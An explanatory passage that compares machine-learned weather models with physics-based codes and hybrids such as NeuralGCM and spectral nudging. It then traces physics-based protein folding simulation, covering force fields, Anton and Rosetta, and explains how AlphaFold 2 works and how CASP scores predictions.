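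Pangu-Weather's four networks showed a similar trade-off. Run on its own, the 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but tiny errors grew too slowly. With the 1-hour network, they grew almost as they do in a physics-based code, but useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than the Lorenz experiment's because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, and errors build up with every run. The 1-hour network also produced small-scale variation that ERA5 hardly contains, so some of its fast error growth may be an artefact.

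Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that learned models forecast so well in large part because they leave out the small scales. The networks learn the average effect of small processes on large ones without simulating the fast-growing errors those processes introduce. If so, a learned model can forecast next week's weather more accurately than a physics-based code and still be the wrong tool for some scientific questions. Someone who used it to estimate how much forecasts would improve with better observations would overestimate the gain, because in the learned model each reduction in the starting error keeps improving the forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect the missing physics to matter most in simulations of future climate, and leave open whether it also contributes to learned models' trouble with unprecedented storms.

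## How much do learned weather models owe to physics-based codes, and can the two be combined?

GraphCast, GenCast and their successors train on ERA5 and start each forecast from an analysis of the current atmosphere. Physics-based codes help to produce both. GraphCast was trained on output from ECMWF's 2016 code, and it beat HRES, which ran a newer version of that code.

### What a network learns from ERA5

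Few instruments measure the wind over the open Pacific, but ERA5 has a wind there for every hour since 1940. The forecast code fills in these winds using equations that link wind to pressure and temperature. Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from nature* that networks trained on such data learn these physical relationships without anyone specifying them. For example, GraphCast's developers trained it on 39 years of maps in which wind and pressure were consistent with each other, but never coded the relationship between them.

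GraphCast can forecast better than ECMWF's code because observations correct each of the analyses that make up ERA5, its training data. Suppose the code predicts that a town will warm by 3 degrees between noon and 6 pm, but thermometers there show a rise of 4. The analysis combines the two and gives a rise of, say, 3.8. A network trained on the analysis learns most of the correction. Over a stretch of ocean without observations, the analysis keeps the code's prediction, so the network learns the code's error.

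Training on a reanalysis may also waste information. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-DOP*, an article in ECMWF's newsletter, that data assimilation relies on simplified formulas to link satellite readings to the weather and struggles to use everything in the observations. A network trained only on the resulting analysis can't recover what the formulas left out.

### The daily starting state

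GraphCast needs less than a minute for a ten-day forecast, not counting the time to produce the analysis it starts from. To produce an analysis, ECMWF's assimilation system takes in more than 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation for HRES assimilation and forecasting at about 1,000 node-hours, a node being one machine in a supercomputer. A slide in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) shows the same assimilation systems feeding both ECMWF's physics-based and learned models.

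Retraining can also adapt a network to one centre's analyses. Subich (2024), in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, retrained GraphCast briefly on Canadian analyses from July 2019 to December 2021. When both versions started from a Canadian analysis, the retrained one was significantly better than the original at lead times of one to ten days, and it also beat Canada's physics-based forecast. A weather service can therefore adapt a network to its own analyses fairly easily, but it still has to produce those analyses.

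### Forecasting from observations alone

Aardvark Weather, built by Allen and colleagues, runs without a physics-based code. Its first network, the encoder, turns recent readings from weather stations, ships, balloons and satellites into a map of the current atmosphere, with no earlier forecast to fill the gaps. A second network moves the map forward one day at a time, and a third converts the result into forecasts for individual weather stations. Aardvark uses about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems, and its grid spacing is 1.5 degrees, or about 170 kilometres at the equator. A full forecast takes about a second on four graphics chips.

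In tests on 2018 weather, Aardvark matched or beat GFS, the American physics-based model, at most lead times, except on 500-hectopascal height, the standard measure of large pressure patterns. For most quantities it approached the accuracy of HRES. In the 2024 preprint of the same work, Vaughan, Markou and colleagues had reported lower errors than HRES for some winds, humidity and temperature, starting between day five and day eight. Both versions measure every system's errors against ERA5, which favours Aardvark because it was trained to reproduce ERA5.

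The comparison with weather stations is more independent. Aardvark was competitive there with a version of HRES that the team had corrected for each station's usual biases, and its temperature forecasts for West Africa and the Pacific were better at every lead time.

Aardvark's training still depended on a physics-based code. The developers trained the encoder to reproduce ERA5 from raw readings. They trained the second network on ERA5 maps going back to 1979, then adjusted it to the encoder's output. They did this because many instruments have short records. Only the part of the model that makes station forecasts was trained directly on measurements.

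ECMWF's GraphDOP depends much less on physics-based codes. Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024) trained it on observations from 2004 to 2021. It takes the readings from one 12-hour period and predicts those of the next, including the radiation satellites will measure. The network has to learn from the data how radiation relates to temperature and wind. To draw a weather map, the developers have it predict what a balloon or thermometer would record at every point of a grid.

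They excluded one kind of satellite wind data because producing it usually requires a physics-based forecast. But they used ERA5 to discard gross errors in some conventional observations, which they call a "partial dependence" on the reanalysis and expect to remove.

In GraphDOP's first results, for the winter of 2022–23, its error for temperature near the ground was 15% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based code one day ahead. At three to five days it was better in the tropics and worse in the northern hemisphere. The one-day comparison somewhat favoured GraphDOP, which had observations about five hours more recent and was compared with an uncorrected physics-based forecast. Alexe and colleagues note that statistical correction can improve such forecasts at weather stations by 10% to 15%. They also acknowledge that GraphDOP's medium-range skill was not yet close to that of the best physics-based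 systems.

A year later the gap had narrowed. Boucher and colleagues compared a newer GraphDOP with the physics-based code at the same resolution, using observations from June 2022:

- For temperature near the ground, GraphDOP's typical error started at 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the code. The two were equal by day four.
- For wind near the ground, GraphDOP was better out to day ten.
- Higher up, outside the tropics, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the physics-based code pulled ahead.

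This result covers one summer month, and GraphDOP had larger errors in winter. It is also trained on squared error, so some of its RMSE advantage probably comes from blurring its forecasts.

ECMWF has since trained AIFS-DOP, a version of its forecasting system, on observations. According to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*, researchers used it to produce a prototype reanalysis for 1981 to 2022 in a single working day. The reanalysis had upper-level winds nearly as accurate as ERA5's at a comparable resolution, but its dry regions were too humid and its hurricanes too weak. ECMWF still regards ERA5 and its successor ERA6 as the foundation for training AI models.

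Ensembles that start from observations are further behind. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tests one and finds it less accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, at every lead time. The gap in CRPS, which scores the whole spread of forecasts, was 71% at day one and 9% to 17% by day ten. By contrast, GenCast, which was trained on ERA5 and starts from an analysis, beat ENS on 97% of targets. The gap is largest on the first day, when a forecast depends most on its starting state. This suggests that estimating the present atmosphere is the hardest part to learn from observations.

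A network can already forecast the next few hours of weather over a well-observed region without physics-derived data. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, built ObsCast, which forecasts weather near the ground up to 18 hours ahead on a grid of about 5 kilometres. They first trained a network to fill in the map between weather stations using satellite and radar data, with the station readings as the correct answers, and then trained a second network to forecast those maps.

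Over the United States, ObsCast had lower errors than HRES, GFS and the American high-resolution code HRRR for most quantities and lead times, even at stations held out of training. Its advantage in rain forecasts lasted four to eight hours. HRRR did slightly better on temperature beyond 14 hours, and much better at longer lead times along the northern border, where weather arrives from Canada, which ObsCast does not fully cover. Zhao and colleagues report that global models trained only on observations still perform significantly worse than operational codes.

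These results suggest that networks need physics-derived data least near the ground, where there are many instruments, and most in the upper air beyond the first day or two. That is also where GraphCast gained much of its advantage over HRES. The comparison is imperfect because GraphDOP's upper-air maps have a grid about four times as coarse as GraphCast's and its approach is newer. Developers can also add observations to a model that uses physics-derived data, and *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes using raw observations to raise the resolution and accuracy of global models.

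### NeuralGCM: keeping the equations of motion

A hybrid model keeps some of the physical equations and learns the rest. NeuralGCM, the best-known example in weather, has two main parts. The dynamical core is ordinary simulation code that solves the equations for large-scale air motion and heat, including the effects of gravity and the Earth's rotation. A neural network replaces the parameterisations for clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes. It takes the values in one column of air and outputs the combined effect of these processes on that column. The model applies the same network to every column on the globe. Running the network takes about 1.5 times as much computation as a step of the core.

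Developers could train such a network separately and then plug it into the code. The trouble is that each step starts from the result of the last, so small errors accumulate. NeuralGCM's developers instead trained the network while it was connected to the equations. A small example shows how this works. Suppose a column of air is 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings. In each step the equations remove a tenth of the difference, and the network adds θ degrees for the effect of clouds. The difference after two steps is

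0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + θ) + θ = 8.1 + 1.9θ

If the ERA5 temperature at that time is 10 degrees, the loss is (8.1 + 1.9θ − 10)², which is zero when θ is 1. When θ is 0, the slope of the loss is 2 × (−1.9) × 1.9, or about −7.2, so gradient descent raises θ. The 1.9θ is the sum of the θ added in the second step and the 0.9θ left from the first after the equations remove a tenth of it. The training program can calculate that 0.9 only if it can differentiate the equations as well as the network.

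Most weather codes don't provide these derivatives. NeuralGCM's developers wrote the core in JAX, a Python library that calculates them automatically. *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) calls this crucial for training. Running many steps before calculating the loss also penalises errors that accumulate. In the example, a θ of 1.1 is wrong by only 0.1 in a single step, but over many steps the column would settle at 11 degrees instead of 10.

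*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* reports that NeuralGCM is competitive with learned models such as GraphCast for forecasts of one to ten days, and with ENS for forecasts of up to 15 days. Given sea surface temperatures, it also reproduced the course of global temperature over several decades. However, it does not extrapolate to climates very different from today's. Its equations of motion would still hold in a much warmer world, but its neural network learned to represent clouds from data on the recent past.

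A later version learned rain from satellite measurements instead of from ERA5's less reliable rain estimates. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) reports that this version simulated average rain, extreme rain and the daily cycle of rain substantially better than traditional climate models and ERA5. It also substantially outperformed ENS at forecasting rain. Its coarse grid limits its practical use for weather forecasts. It can stay stable over decades, but the developers trained several copies from different random starting parameters and kept the most stable one, so the method doesn't reliably produce a stable model.

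### Steering a physics-based code

The Canadian weather service found a way to improve its physics-based code's forecasts with a learned model, without changing the code's formulas. Husain and colleagues (2024) noticed that GraphCast forecast large weather patterns better than the Canadian code, especially at longer range, but blurred the details. They let the code compute the details and steered its large patterns towards GraphCast's forecast. The technique, called spectral nudging, splits each weather map into waves of different lengths and adjusts only the long ones.

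ECMWF researchers have applied the method to the centre's own code, with a pull towards a learned forecast at every time step. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes the scheme. For a quantity *X*, such as temperature, it adds one term to the equation:

rate of change of *X* = physics + (*X*(learned) − *X*) / τ

Husain and colleagues used a τ of 12 hours. If the physics-based forecast is 6 degrees colder than the learned one and nothing else changes, the gap shrinks to about 2.2 degrees after 12 hours and 0.8 after a day. The pull acts only on waves longer than 2,000 kilometres below the stratosphere, and only on the air's rotation and a version of temperature adjusted for moisture. Smaller features, such as fronts and the cores of storms, develop freely according to the code.

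Steering a physics-based code towards a learned model works better for some quantities than others. The ECMWF researchers left out the spreading and converging of air because an early attempt to steer it disturbed the atmosphere's tides. *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025), which steers a typhoon code towards the learned model FuXi, leaves out humidity because Husain and colleagues found that including it weakened forecasts of cyclone intensity. It also leaves the code unsteered in the lowest layer of air, where FuXi has too few levels to be a useful guide.

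The method extends to ensembles. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) steers each physics-based forecast towards a different member of the learned ensemble, AIFS ENS. Steering them all towards the same learned forecast would make them too similar, so the ensemble would understate the uncertainty.

### How much of the gap a hybrid closes

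NeuralGCM is the best evidence that replacing only part of a physics-based code can close most of the accuracy gap with learned models. It keeps the equations of motion and is competitive with GraphCast, which suggests that it achieves most of GraphCast's improvement over HRES, at least on the measures tested. This inference is rough because "competitive" covers many quantities and lead times, and NeuralGCM does better on some and worse on others. Like GraphCast, NeuralGCM was trained on ERA5, which gives it an advantage when forecasts are scored against ERA5. Learned ensembles have also improved since 2023, so a hybrid that matched that year's models may now be behind.

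A simple calculation gives an idea of how steering affects large patterns. Suppose that without steering the code drifts away from the learned forecast at a steady *d* degrees per hour. After five days the two are 120 × *d* degrees apart. With steering, the gap stops growing when the pull balances the drift, at *d* × τ, or 12 × *d* degrees for τ = 12 hours. The steered code is then only a tenth as far from the learned forecast, so it should share most of the learned model's advantage at wavelengths above 2,000 kilometres. In reality the drift isn't steady, and differences in the atmosphere tend to grow by themselves, but a 12-hour pull acts much faster than large-scale errors grow, since they take a day or more to double. Steering can improve local rain or a storm's winds only indirectly, by putting the larger weather systems in better places.

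These two kinds of hybrid leave different parts readable. In NeuralGCM, a reader can still follow how pressure differences and the Earth's rotation move the air. But if a forecast is three degrees too cold over a snowfield at dawn, the reader can tell only that the learned part cooled the air too much. ECMWF's code handles radiation and turbulence in separate routines, so the reader could tell which was responsible. NeuralGCM's network is also trained to correct any source of forecast error, so it may be compensating for the core's coarse grid as well as representing clouds.

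It may be possible to keep more of the code readable. The paper on NeuralGCM's rain forecasts proposes combining the model's differentiable core with traditional parameterisations and using data to fit only their constants. For example, gradient descent could choose the threshold in Kessler's rain formula, and people could still read the formula and question the number. This would work only as well as the formulas allow.

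A steered code keeps all its routines, and the pull is one more term that forecasters can record and map. Where the pull is strong, the physics and the network give different forecasts, but the term doesn't show why the network's forecast differs. If the pull moves a hurricane's landfall from Louisiana to Florida, forecasters can still use the code to explain the strength of the storm's rain, but the reason for its track is inside the network.

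## How far did physics-based simulation of protein folding get?

Physics-based simulations folded some small proteins correctly, but they were never the best tools for predicting protein structure in general, as physics-based codes were for weather forecasting until neural networks overtook them. Before AlphaFold, the best predictors for most proteins relied heavily on structures already determined in laboratories.

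### From a chain to a shape

The amino acids in a protein's chain come in 20 common kinds. All share the same backbone atoms but differ in their side chains, small groups of atoms that may be oily, electrically charged or bulky. Biologists call each amino acid in a chain a residue, and a typical human protein has around 400. In water, many chains fold by themselves into a compact shape, with some stretches coiled into helices and others lined up in flat sheets. Much of what a protein does in the cell depends on this shape.

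The American biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme, ribonuclease A, with chemicals and found that it regained its shape and activity once he removed them. In 1973 he formally stated the hypothesis that a protein's folded shape is the one with the lowest free energy in its normal surroundings, so that the sequence alone determines it. Free energy, *G*, combines two quantities:

*G* = *H* − *TS*

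Here *H* is the energy, *T* is the temperature and *S* is the entropy, which measures how many arrangements the chain and the surrounding water can take. Folding lowers the energy by bringing together atoms that attract each other, but it also takes away most of the chain's freedom to move. The hypothesis has a few known exceptions. Where it holds, a programmer who can calculate the free energy of every shape only has to find the shape with the lowest.

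Nobody can find a protein's folded shape by trying every possible one, as the American biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, and testing ten trillion of them a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins often fold in less than a second. The energy must therefore slope towards the folded shape from many directions, like the sides of a funnel, and a simulation that reproduces those slopes should fold the chain without trying every shape.

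### A formula for the energy

Researchers call the step-by-step simulation of a protein's atoms molecular dynamics, and the energy formula behind it a force field. Polêto and Lemkul (2022), in *Integration of experimental data and use of automated fitting methods in developing protein force fields*, give the common form, which in simplified notation is

*U* = Σ *k*₁(*b* − *b*₀)² + Σ *k*₂(θ − θ₀)² + Σ *k*₃[1 + cos(*n*φ − δ)] + Σ 4ε[(σ/*r*)¹² − (σ/*r*)⁶] + Σ *C q*₁*q*₂/*r*

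Each Σ adds up one kind of term over all the bonds, angles or pairs of atoms in the simulation. Energies are in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) and distances are in ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre).

- The first sum is for bonds. It treats each chemical bond as a spring with a natural length *b*₀, about 1.5 Å between two carbon atoms. If the stiffness *k*₁ is 300, stretching a bond by 0.1 Å costs 3 kcal/mol. Developers take the lengths and stiffnesses from crystals and from the frequencies at which bonds vibrate.
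- The second does the same for the angle θ between neighbouring bonds, with constants from the same kinds of measurement.
- The third is for torsions, or twists of the chain around a bond. The number *n* sets how many low points there are in a full turn, and δ sets where they lie. Developers fit these constants to quantum-mechanical calculations on very short pieces of chain, then adjust them to match experiments on whole proteins.
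- The fourth is for atoms that are close but not bonded. The twelfth power pushes apart atoms that almost overlap, and the sixth power pulls together atoms a little further apart. The constants σ and ε set the size of the atoms and the strength of the attraction. Developers fit them to crystals, to quantum calculations, and to properties of pure liquids such as how much space each molecule takes up.
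- The fifth is for electric charges. Opposite charges lower the energy and like charges raise it, more strongly at short distances. The constant *C* is 332 in these units. The charges *q* come from quantum calculations on isolated molecules or from fitting to measured properties of liquids.

People can read this formula as easily as Kessler's rain formula in a weather code, and the same constants apply to any sequence. But some constants compensate for what the formula leaves out. In a real molecule, electrons shift towards nearby positive charges, whereas most force fields give each atom a fixed charge. Developers therefore exaggerate the charges to imitate the average effect of water. The charges in CHARMM, a widely used family of force fields, start from a separation of charge about 20% larger than the one calculated for the molecule alone. The torsion terms also correct errors in the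 other terms for atoms three bonds apart, so a torsion constant doesn't only measure how hard it is to twist a bond.

Known protein structures also influence the constants. Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2010), in *Improved side-chain torsion potentials for the Amber ff99SB protein force field*, simulated helices and compared the side-chain positions with statistics from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. They picked the four residue types that differed most and refitted their torsion terms to new quantum calculations. Weather codes undergo the same kind of tuning.

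### Tiny steps and small differences

At each step, the program calculates the force on every atom from the slope of the energy, divides it by the atom's mass to get the acceleration, and moves the atom accordingly. The steps have to be much shorter than the molecule's fastest vibrations, so they typically last 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). At room temperature a carbon atom moves at about 800 metres per second, so it travels about 0.016 Å in one step, roughly a hundredth of a bond length. Simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps, and each step requires calculating the forces on thousands of atoms, most of them in the surrounding water.

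Many short simulations can partly replace a long one. *Molecular simulation of ab initio protein folding for a millisecond folder NTL9(1-39)* (2010) reports a small number of folding events for a protein fragment that takes about 1.5 milliseconds to fold, from runs of up to about 40 microseconds on many graphics processors. If folding is equally likely to happen at any moment, a 40-microsecond run has a 2.6% chance of including a folding event (1 − e^(−40/1500)), so a thousand such runs should give about 26 events. The simulations also needed less computation because they treated water as a continuous medium instead of as separate molecules.

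More computation doesn't remove the other difficulty, which is that folding depends on a small difference between large quantities. The energy and entropy changes in folding can each be worth around 100 kcal/mol, but they oppose each other, and the folded state ends up ahead by only a few. The ratio of folded to unfolded molecules is

folded / unfolded = e^(Δ*G*/*RT*)

where Δ*G* is the advantage of the folded state and *RT* is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. With an advantage of 3 kcal/mol, folded molecules are about 160 times as common as unfolded ones. If errors in the force field shift the balance by 4 kcal/mol, the unfolded state is ahead by 1, and the simulated protein is folded only about 16% of the time. Those errors amount to just 4% of a term of 100 kcal/mol.

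Errors of that size are easy to make. A hydrogen atom with a charge of 0.3 and an oxygen atom with a charge of −0.5, placed 2 Å apart, contribute about −25 kcal/mol to the energy. If both charges were 10% larger, that pair would lower the energy by another 5 kcal/mol, although neighbouring atoms of opposite charge would cancel much of the change.

### Twelve small proteins on Anton

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, dealt with the number of steps by building Anton, a supercomputer with chips designed for molecular dynamics. *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010) reported millisecond-scale simulations that included every atom of the protein and the water. John Jumper, a co-author, later led the work on AlphaFold 2.

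The best-known result came a year later, when Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011), in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, simulated 12 proteins of 10 to 80 residues with the same force field. Each run lasted between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond. The team set the temperature near each protein's melting point, where the chain keeps folding and unfolding, and each protein did both at least ten times. The runs total about 8 milliseconds, or four trillion steps of 2 femtoseconds, and contain more than 400 folding or unfolding events.

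Researchers compare a simulated structure with an experimental one by laying one over the other and calculating the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which works like RMSE but uses the distances between matching atoms. For eight of the 12 proteins, the RMSD was below 2 Å, even counting the loose ends of the chains. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues chose each simulated structure by grouping similar snapshots, so the experimental structure didn't influence the choice. The three worst matches were all bundles of three helices, which may be due to a remaining flaw in the force field. The simulated and experimental structures may also differ because the experiments took place at lower temperatures.

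These results are impressive because the formula contains no template of any of the folded shapes. However, the team chose proteins that fold unusually fast, and one of the original 12, the Engrailed homeodomain, was unstable in simulation. They replaced it with another protein of the same overall structure, which did fold. Dill and MacCallum (2012) described the achievement modestly in *The protein-folding problem, 50 years on*, writing that simulations had accurately folded small proteins "in a few cases".

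Simulations also show how the chain folds, which a predicted structure does not. In nine of the 11 proteins that Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues could analyse this way, the chain followed essentially one route, and its overall layout appeared before most of the detailed contacts.

Such an account can be wrong even when the final structure is right. Piana, Lindorff-Larsen and Shaw (2011), in *How Robust Are Protein Folding Simulations with Respect to Force Field Parameterization?*, folded the same small protein, part of villin, with four force fields. All four gave the correct structure, with RMSDs of 0.6 to 1.3 Å, and average folding times of 0.8 to 3.0 microseconds, compared with a measured 0.7. But the order in which the protein's three helices formed depended on the force field. With two of the force fields, the first helix was nearly always the last to form, while with the others it often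 formed first or second. Following every step of the simulations would not show which order was correct.

The agreement on structure also depended partly on the choice of temperature. Piana and colleagues ran each force field at a different temperature, from 360 to 430 kelvin, so that the protein would be folded about 30% of the time in every run. *On the Validation of Protein Force Fields Based on Structural Criteria* points out that none of these temperatures matched the one in the experiments.

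### Larger proteins and longer runs

For larger proteins the results were much worse. According to *The Energy Computation Paradox and ab initio Protein Folding*, physics-based methods had trouble predicting the folds of chains longer than 100 residues, even though 100 residues is small for a protein. *Trajectory-based training enables protein simulations with accurate folding and Boltzmann ensembles* describes a later test by Carlos Simmerling's group on 17 proteins with fewer than 93 residues. The simulations reached a shape within 3 Å of the real one for 16 of them, but for five of the six largest, the most common shape was more than 10 Å off. Someone who didn't already know the real shape would normally pick the most common one, so those five count as failed predictions.

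One explanation was that the simulations were too short to find the right shape. Raval, Piana and colleagues (2012), in *Refinement of protein structure homology models via long, all-atom molecular dynamics simulations*, tested this on 24 proteins from CASP's refinement category, in which entrants try to improve an approximate structure they are given. They started from homology models, which are built from the known structure of a related protein. Each run lasted at least 100 microseconds, more than 100 times as long as earlier attempts, and used a force field already used to fold a varied set of small proteins.

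Most of the models drifted away from the true structure. Raval and colleagues also started simulations from the true structures. Such a simulation doesn't need to search for the right shape, so if it drifts away, the force field is the likely cause. The team concluded from the comparison that force field accuracy was the main limit. Keeping each simulation close to its starting model gave a limited improvement, about as much as the leading alternative methods achieved.

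Relying on physics can therefore reduce accuracy as well as require more computation, because with a flawed force field a longer simulation may only move the protein further from the correct structure. Raval and colleagues knew the correct structures when they did their analysis, and nobody entered simulations as long as theirs in the next contest, CASP10. *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* calls the lack of such long simulations disappointing.

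Zhang, Liang and Zhang (2011), in *Atomic-Level Protein Structure Refinement Using Fragment-Guided Molecular Dynamics Conformation Sampling*, blamed the energy formula, which they argued has no funnel at middle range and so gives a partly wrong structure no clear slope towards the right one. They searched the Protein Data Bank for fragments similar to parts of the model and used the distances within those fragments to reshape the energy. This often improved models whose overall fold was already correct, but it added information from known structures to the physics.

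### Rosetta and other mixed methods

Rosetta, a program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, went much further in this direction. It cuts the sequence into short overlapping stretches and looks up fragments of known structures with similar local sequences. Then it repeatedly replaces a random stretch of the model with one of these fragments. It keeps any change that lowers the energy score, and keeps a change that raises the score by Δ*E* with probability e^(−Δ*E*/*T*), where *T* acts as a temperature. Accepting some worse changes helps keep the search from getting stuck in a poor shape. This Monte Carlo search has no simulated time, so its sequence of moves doesn't show how the protein folds.

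Rosetta's score combines physical terms, such as repulsion between overlapping atoms, with terms fitted to statistics from known structures. The usual way to get a statistical term is

*E* = −*RT* ln(observed frequency / expected frequency)

If two kinds of residue are neighbours in known proteins twice as often as they would be by chance, the pair's score is −0.59 × ln 2, or about −0.4 kcal/mol. A person can read this number, but it reflects how often the pairing occurs and doesn't explain why. *Sampling of the conformational landscape of small proteins with Monte Carlo methods* notes that Rosetta has difficulty modelling shapes that are absent or very rare in the Protein Data Bank.

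Other leading entrants in CASP, such as I-TASSER from Yang Zhang's group, also assembled pieces of known structures. *The protein folding problem* describes the researchers who tried to do without knowledge from databases as a "small scientific community". They hoped that a purely physical method would also show how proteins move and change shape when a drug binds, and would work for artificial chains. Even UNRES and MELD, two methods known for physics, used PsiPred at CASP11 in 2014. PsiPred predicts helices and sheets partly from the sequences of related proteins.

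None of these methods was reliable for a protein with no relative of known structure. CASP scores predictions from 0 to 100, and from 2006 to 2016 the best entrant's typical score on such proteins stayed at roughly 40 or below. A score that low usually means that some of the chain's layout is right and much of the rest is wrong. Pure physics did not solve the problem, partly because it required too much computation. Brini, Simmerling and Dill write in *Protein storytelling through physics* (2020) that physics-based modelling of proteins had until then been "much too expensive and slow".

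### Clues from evolution

The most useful new information before deep learning came from coevolution. Suppose residue 20 of a protein has a positive charge and touches residue 75, which has a negative one. A mutation that makes residue 20 negative makes the two repel each other, so the protein may work badly until a second mutation makes residue 75 positive. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together.

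Researchers can detect this by lining up the sequences of related proteins from many species. If half the sequences have a positive charge at position 20 and half have a negative charge at position 75, the two would occur together by chance in a quarter of them. If they occur together in half, the positions are linked and may be in contact. A protein can have thousands of relatives with known sequences even when none has a known structure, so the method works for many of the proteins that fragment assembly handled worst.

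Links can also be indirect. If residue 20 touches 75 and 75 touches 130, then 20 and 130 will tend to change together even if they don't touch. Around 2010 several groups began to use statistical models that fit all positions at once, to separate direct links from indirect ones. Programs such as Rosetta could then add a penalty to the energy score whenever two residues predicted to touch were far apart. At CASP11 Baker's group used coevolution in this way to predict the structure of a protein of about 250 residues, with unusual accuracy for a protein with no relative of known structure. The method gave poor results for proteins with few related sequences.

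Coevolution greatly narrows the search, but it relies on the record of which mutations survived rather than on calculating the forces between atoms. By 2016 some groups were training neural networks on known structures to predict contacts from coevolution patterns, and CASP entrants had started to rely on these predictions.

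## How does AlphaFold work, and how large was its gain?

DeepMind entered the first version of AlphaFold in CASP13, the 2018 round of the blind contest. Like other leading networks, it used coevolution to predict distances between residues, and a separate procedure then built a structure to fit them. The best scores on the hardest proteins rose above 60 out of 100 in that round, from about 40 two years earlier. For CASP14, in 2020, DeepMind entered an entirely new network, AlphaFold 2, which outputs atom positions directly.

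### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures are about to be determined by experiment, or have been determined but not published, and send out only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to return predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. For CASP14, 97 groups sent in more than 67,000 predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

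The main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far apart each residue's central carbon atom is in the two. The score averages the percentages of residues that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions:

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

If a prediction for a 100-residue protein puts 40 residues within 1 Å, 65 within 2 Å, 85 within 4 Å and 95 within 8 Å, its score is (40 + 65 + 85 + 95)/4, or about 71. A residue within 1 Å counts towards all four percentages, while one 5 Å off counts only towards the last.

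GDT_TS is less sensitive than RMSD to a few very large errors. If 95 residues are off by 0.5 Å and a loose end of five residues is off by 20 Å, the RMSD is 4.5 Å, which suggests a poor model, but the GDT_TS is 95. AlphaFold's developers therefore also report the RMSD of the best-fitting 95% of residues, which in this example is 0.5 Å.

A prediction that scores above 50 usually has the right overall fold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues treat a score above 90 as competitive with experiment, because experimental structures contain errors too. That level corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.5 Å over the whole chain.

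### From a sequence to a structure

AlphaFold 2 starts with evolutionary evidence that earlier methods also used, the sequences of related proteins. As Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, standard programs search databases for these sequences and align them in a table with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. One of the databases groups about 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. If the Protein Data Bank has structures of similar proteins, the network can also use a few of them as templates.

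The network then works on two tables. One represents the lined-up sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues in the target protein, so a chain of 100 residues gives 10,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers that comes to hold information about how the two residues lie relative to each other.

The Evoformer, a stack of 48 network blocks, refines the two tables together. Each block uses the sequences to update the pairs. For any two positions, it multiplies numbers from the two columns within each sequence and averages the products over all the sequences. Suppose the numbers are +1 for a positive charge and −1 for a negative one. If positions 20 and 75 always have opposite charges, every product is −1 and so is the average. If the two charges vary independently and both signs are equally common, the average is close to zero. In the real network, training determines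 what the numbers represent, so they can capture links other than charge.

The network also uses the pair table to update the sequences. It updates each sequence by attention, a weighted average in which every position draws on the others, and the table influences the weights. Positions that seem close together can therefore affect each other more in the next update.

If residue 20 is 5 Å from residue 75, and 75 is 6 Å from residue 130, then 20 and 130 can't be more than 11 Å apart. A table of pairs that breaks this rule doesn't describe any possible object. The Evoformer therefore also updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that includes it. This doesn't force the table to obey the rule, but it makes consistent tables easy to learn.

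The next part, the structure module, turns the tables into a shape. It represents each residue's backbone as a rigid triangle. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them in several rounds, using the pair table and their current positions. At this stage it ignores the bonds that join one residue to the next, so any part of the chain can move without moving the rest. Small networks then predict the angles of the side chains.

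Finally, the program feeds the output back into the network as extra input and repeats the calculation, for four passes in all. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling and report that it improves accuracy markedly for little extra training time. On one graphics processor, the current version takes about a minute for a protein of 384 residues and about two hours for one of 2,500, not counting the database search.

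### What the developers built in

The knowledge built into AlphaFold 2 is mostly geometric. The triangle updates reflect the need for distances to fit together in space. The structure module makes each adjustment relative to the residue's own position and orientation, so rotating the whole protein doesn't change the prediction. The training loss lines up the predicted and true structures on one residue, measures how far every atom is from its true position, up to a cap, and repeats this for every other residue. A mirror image of the right structure scores badly, even though all its internal distances are correct.

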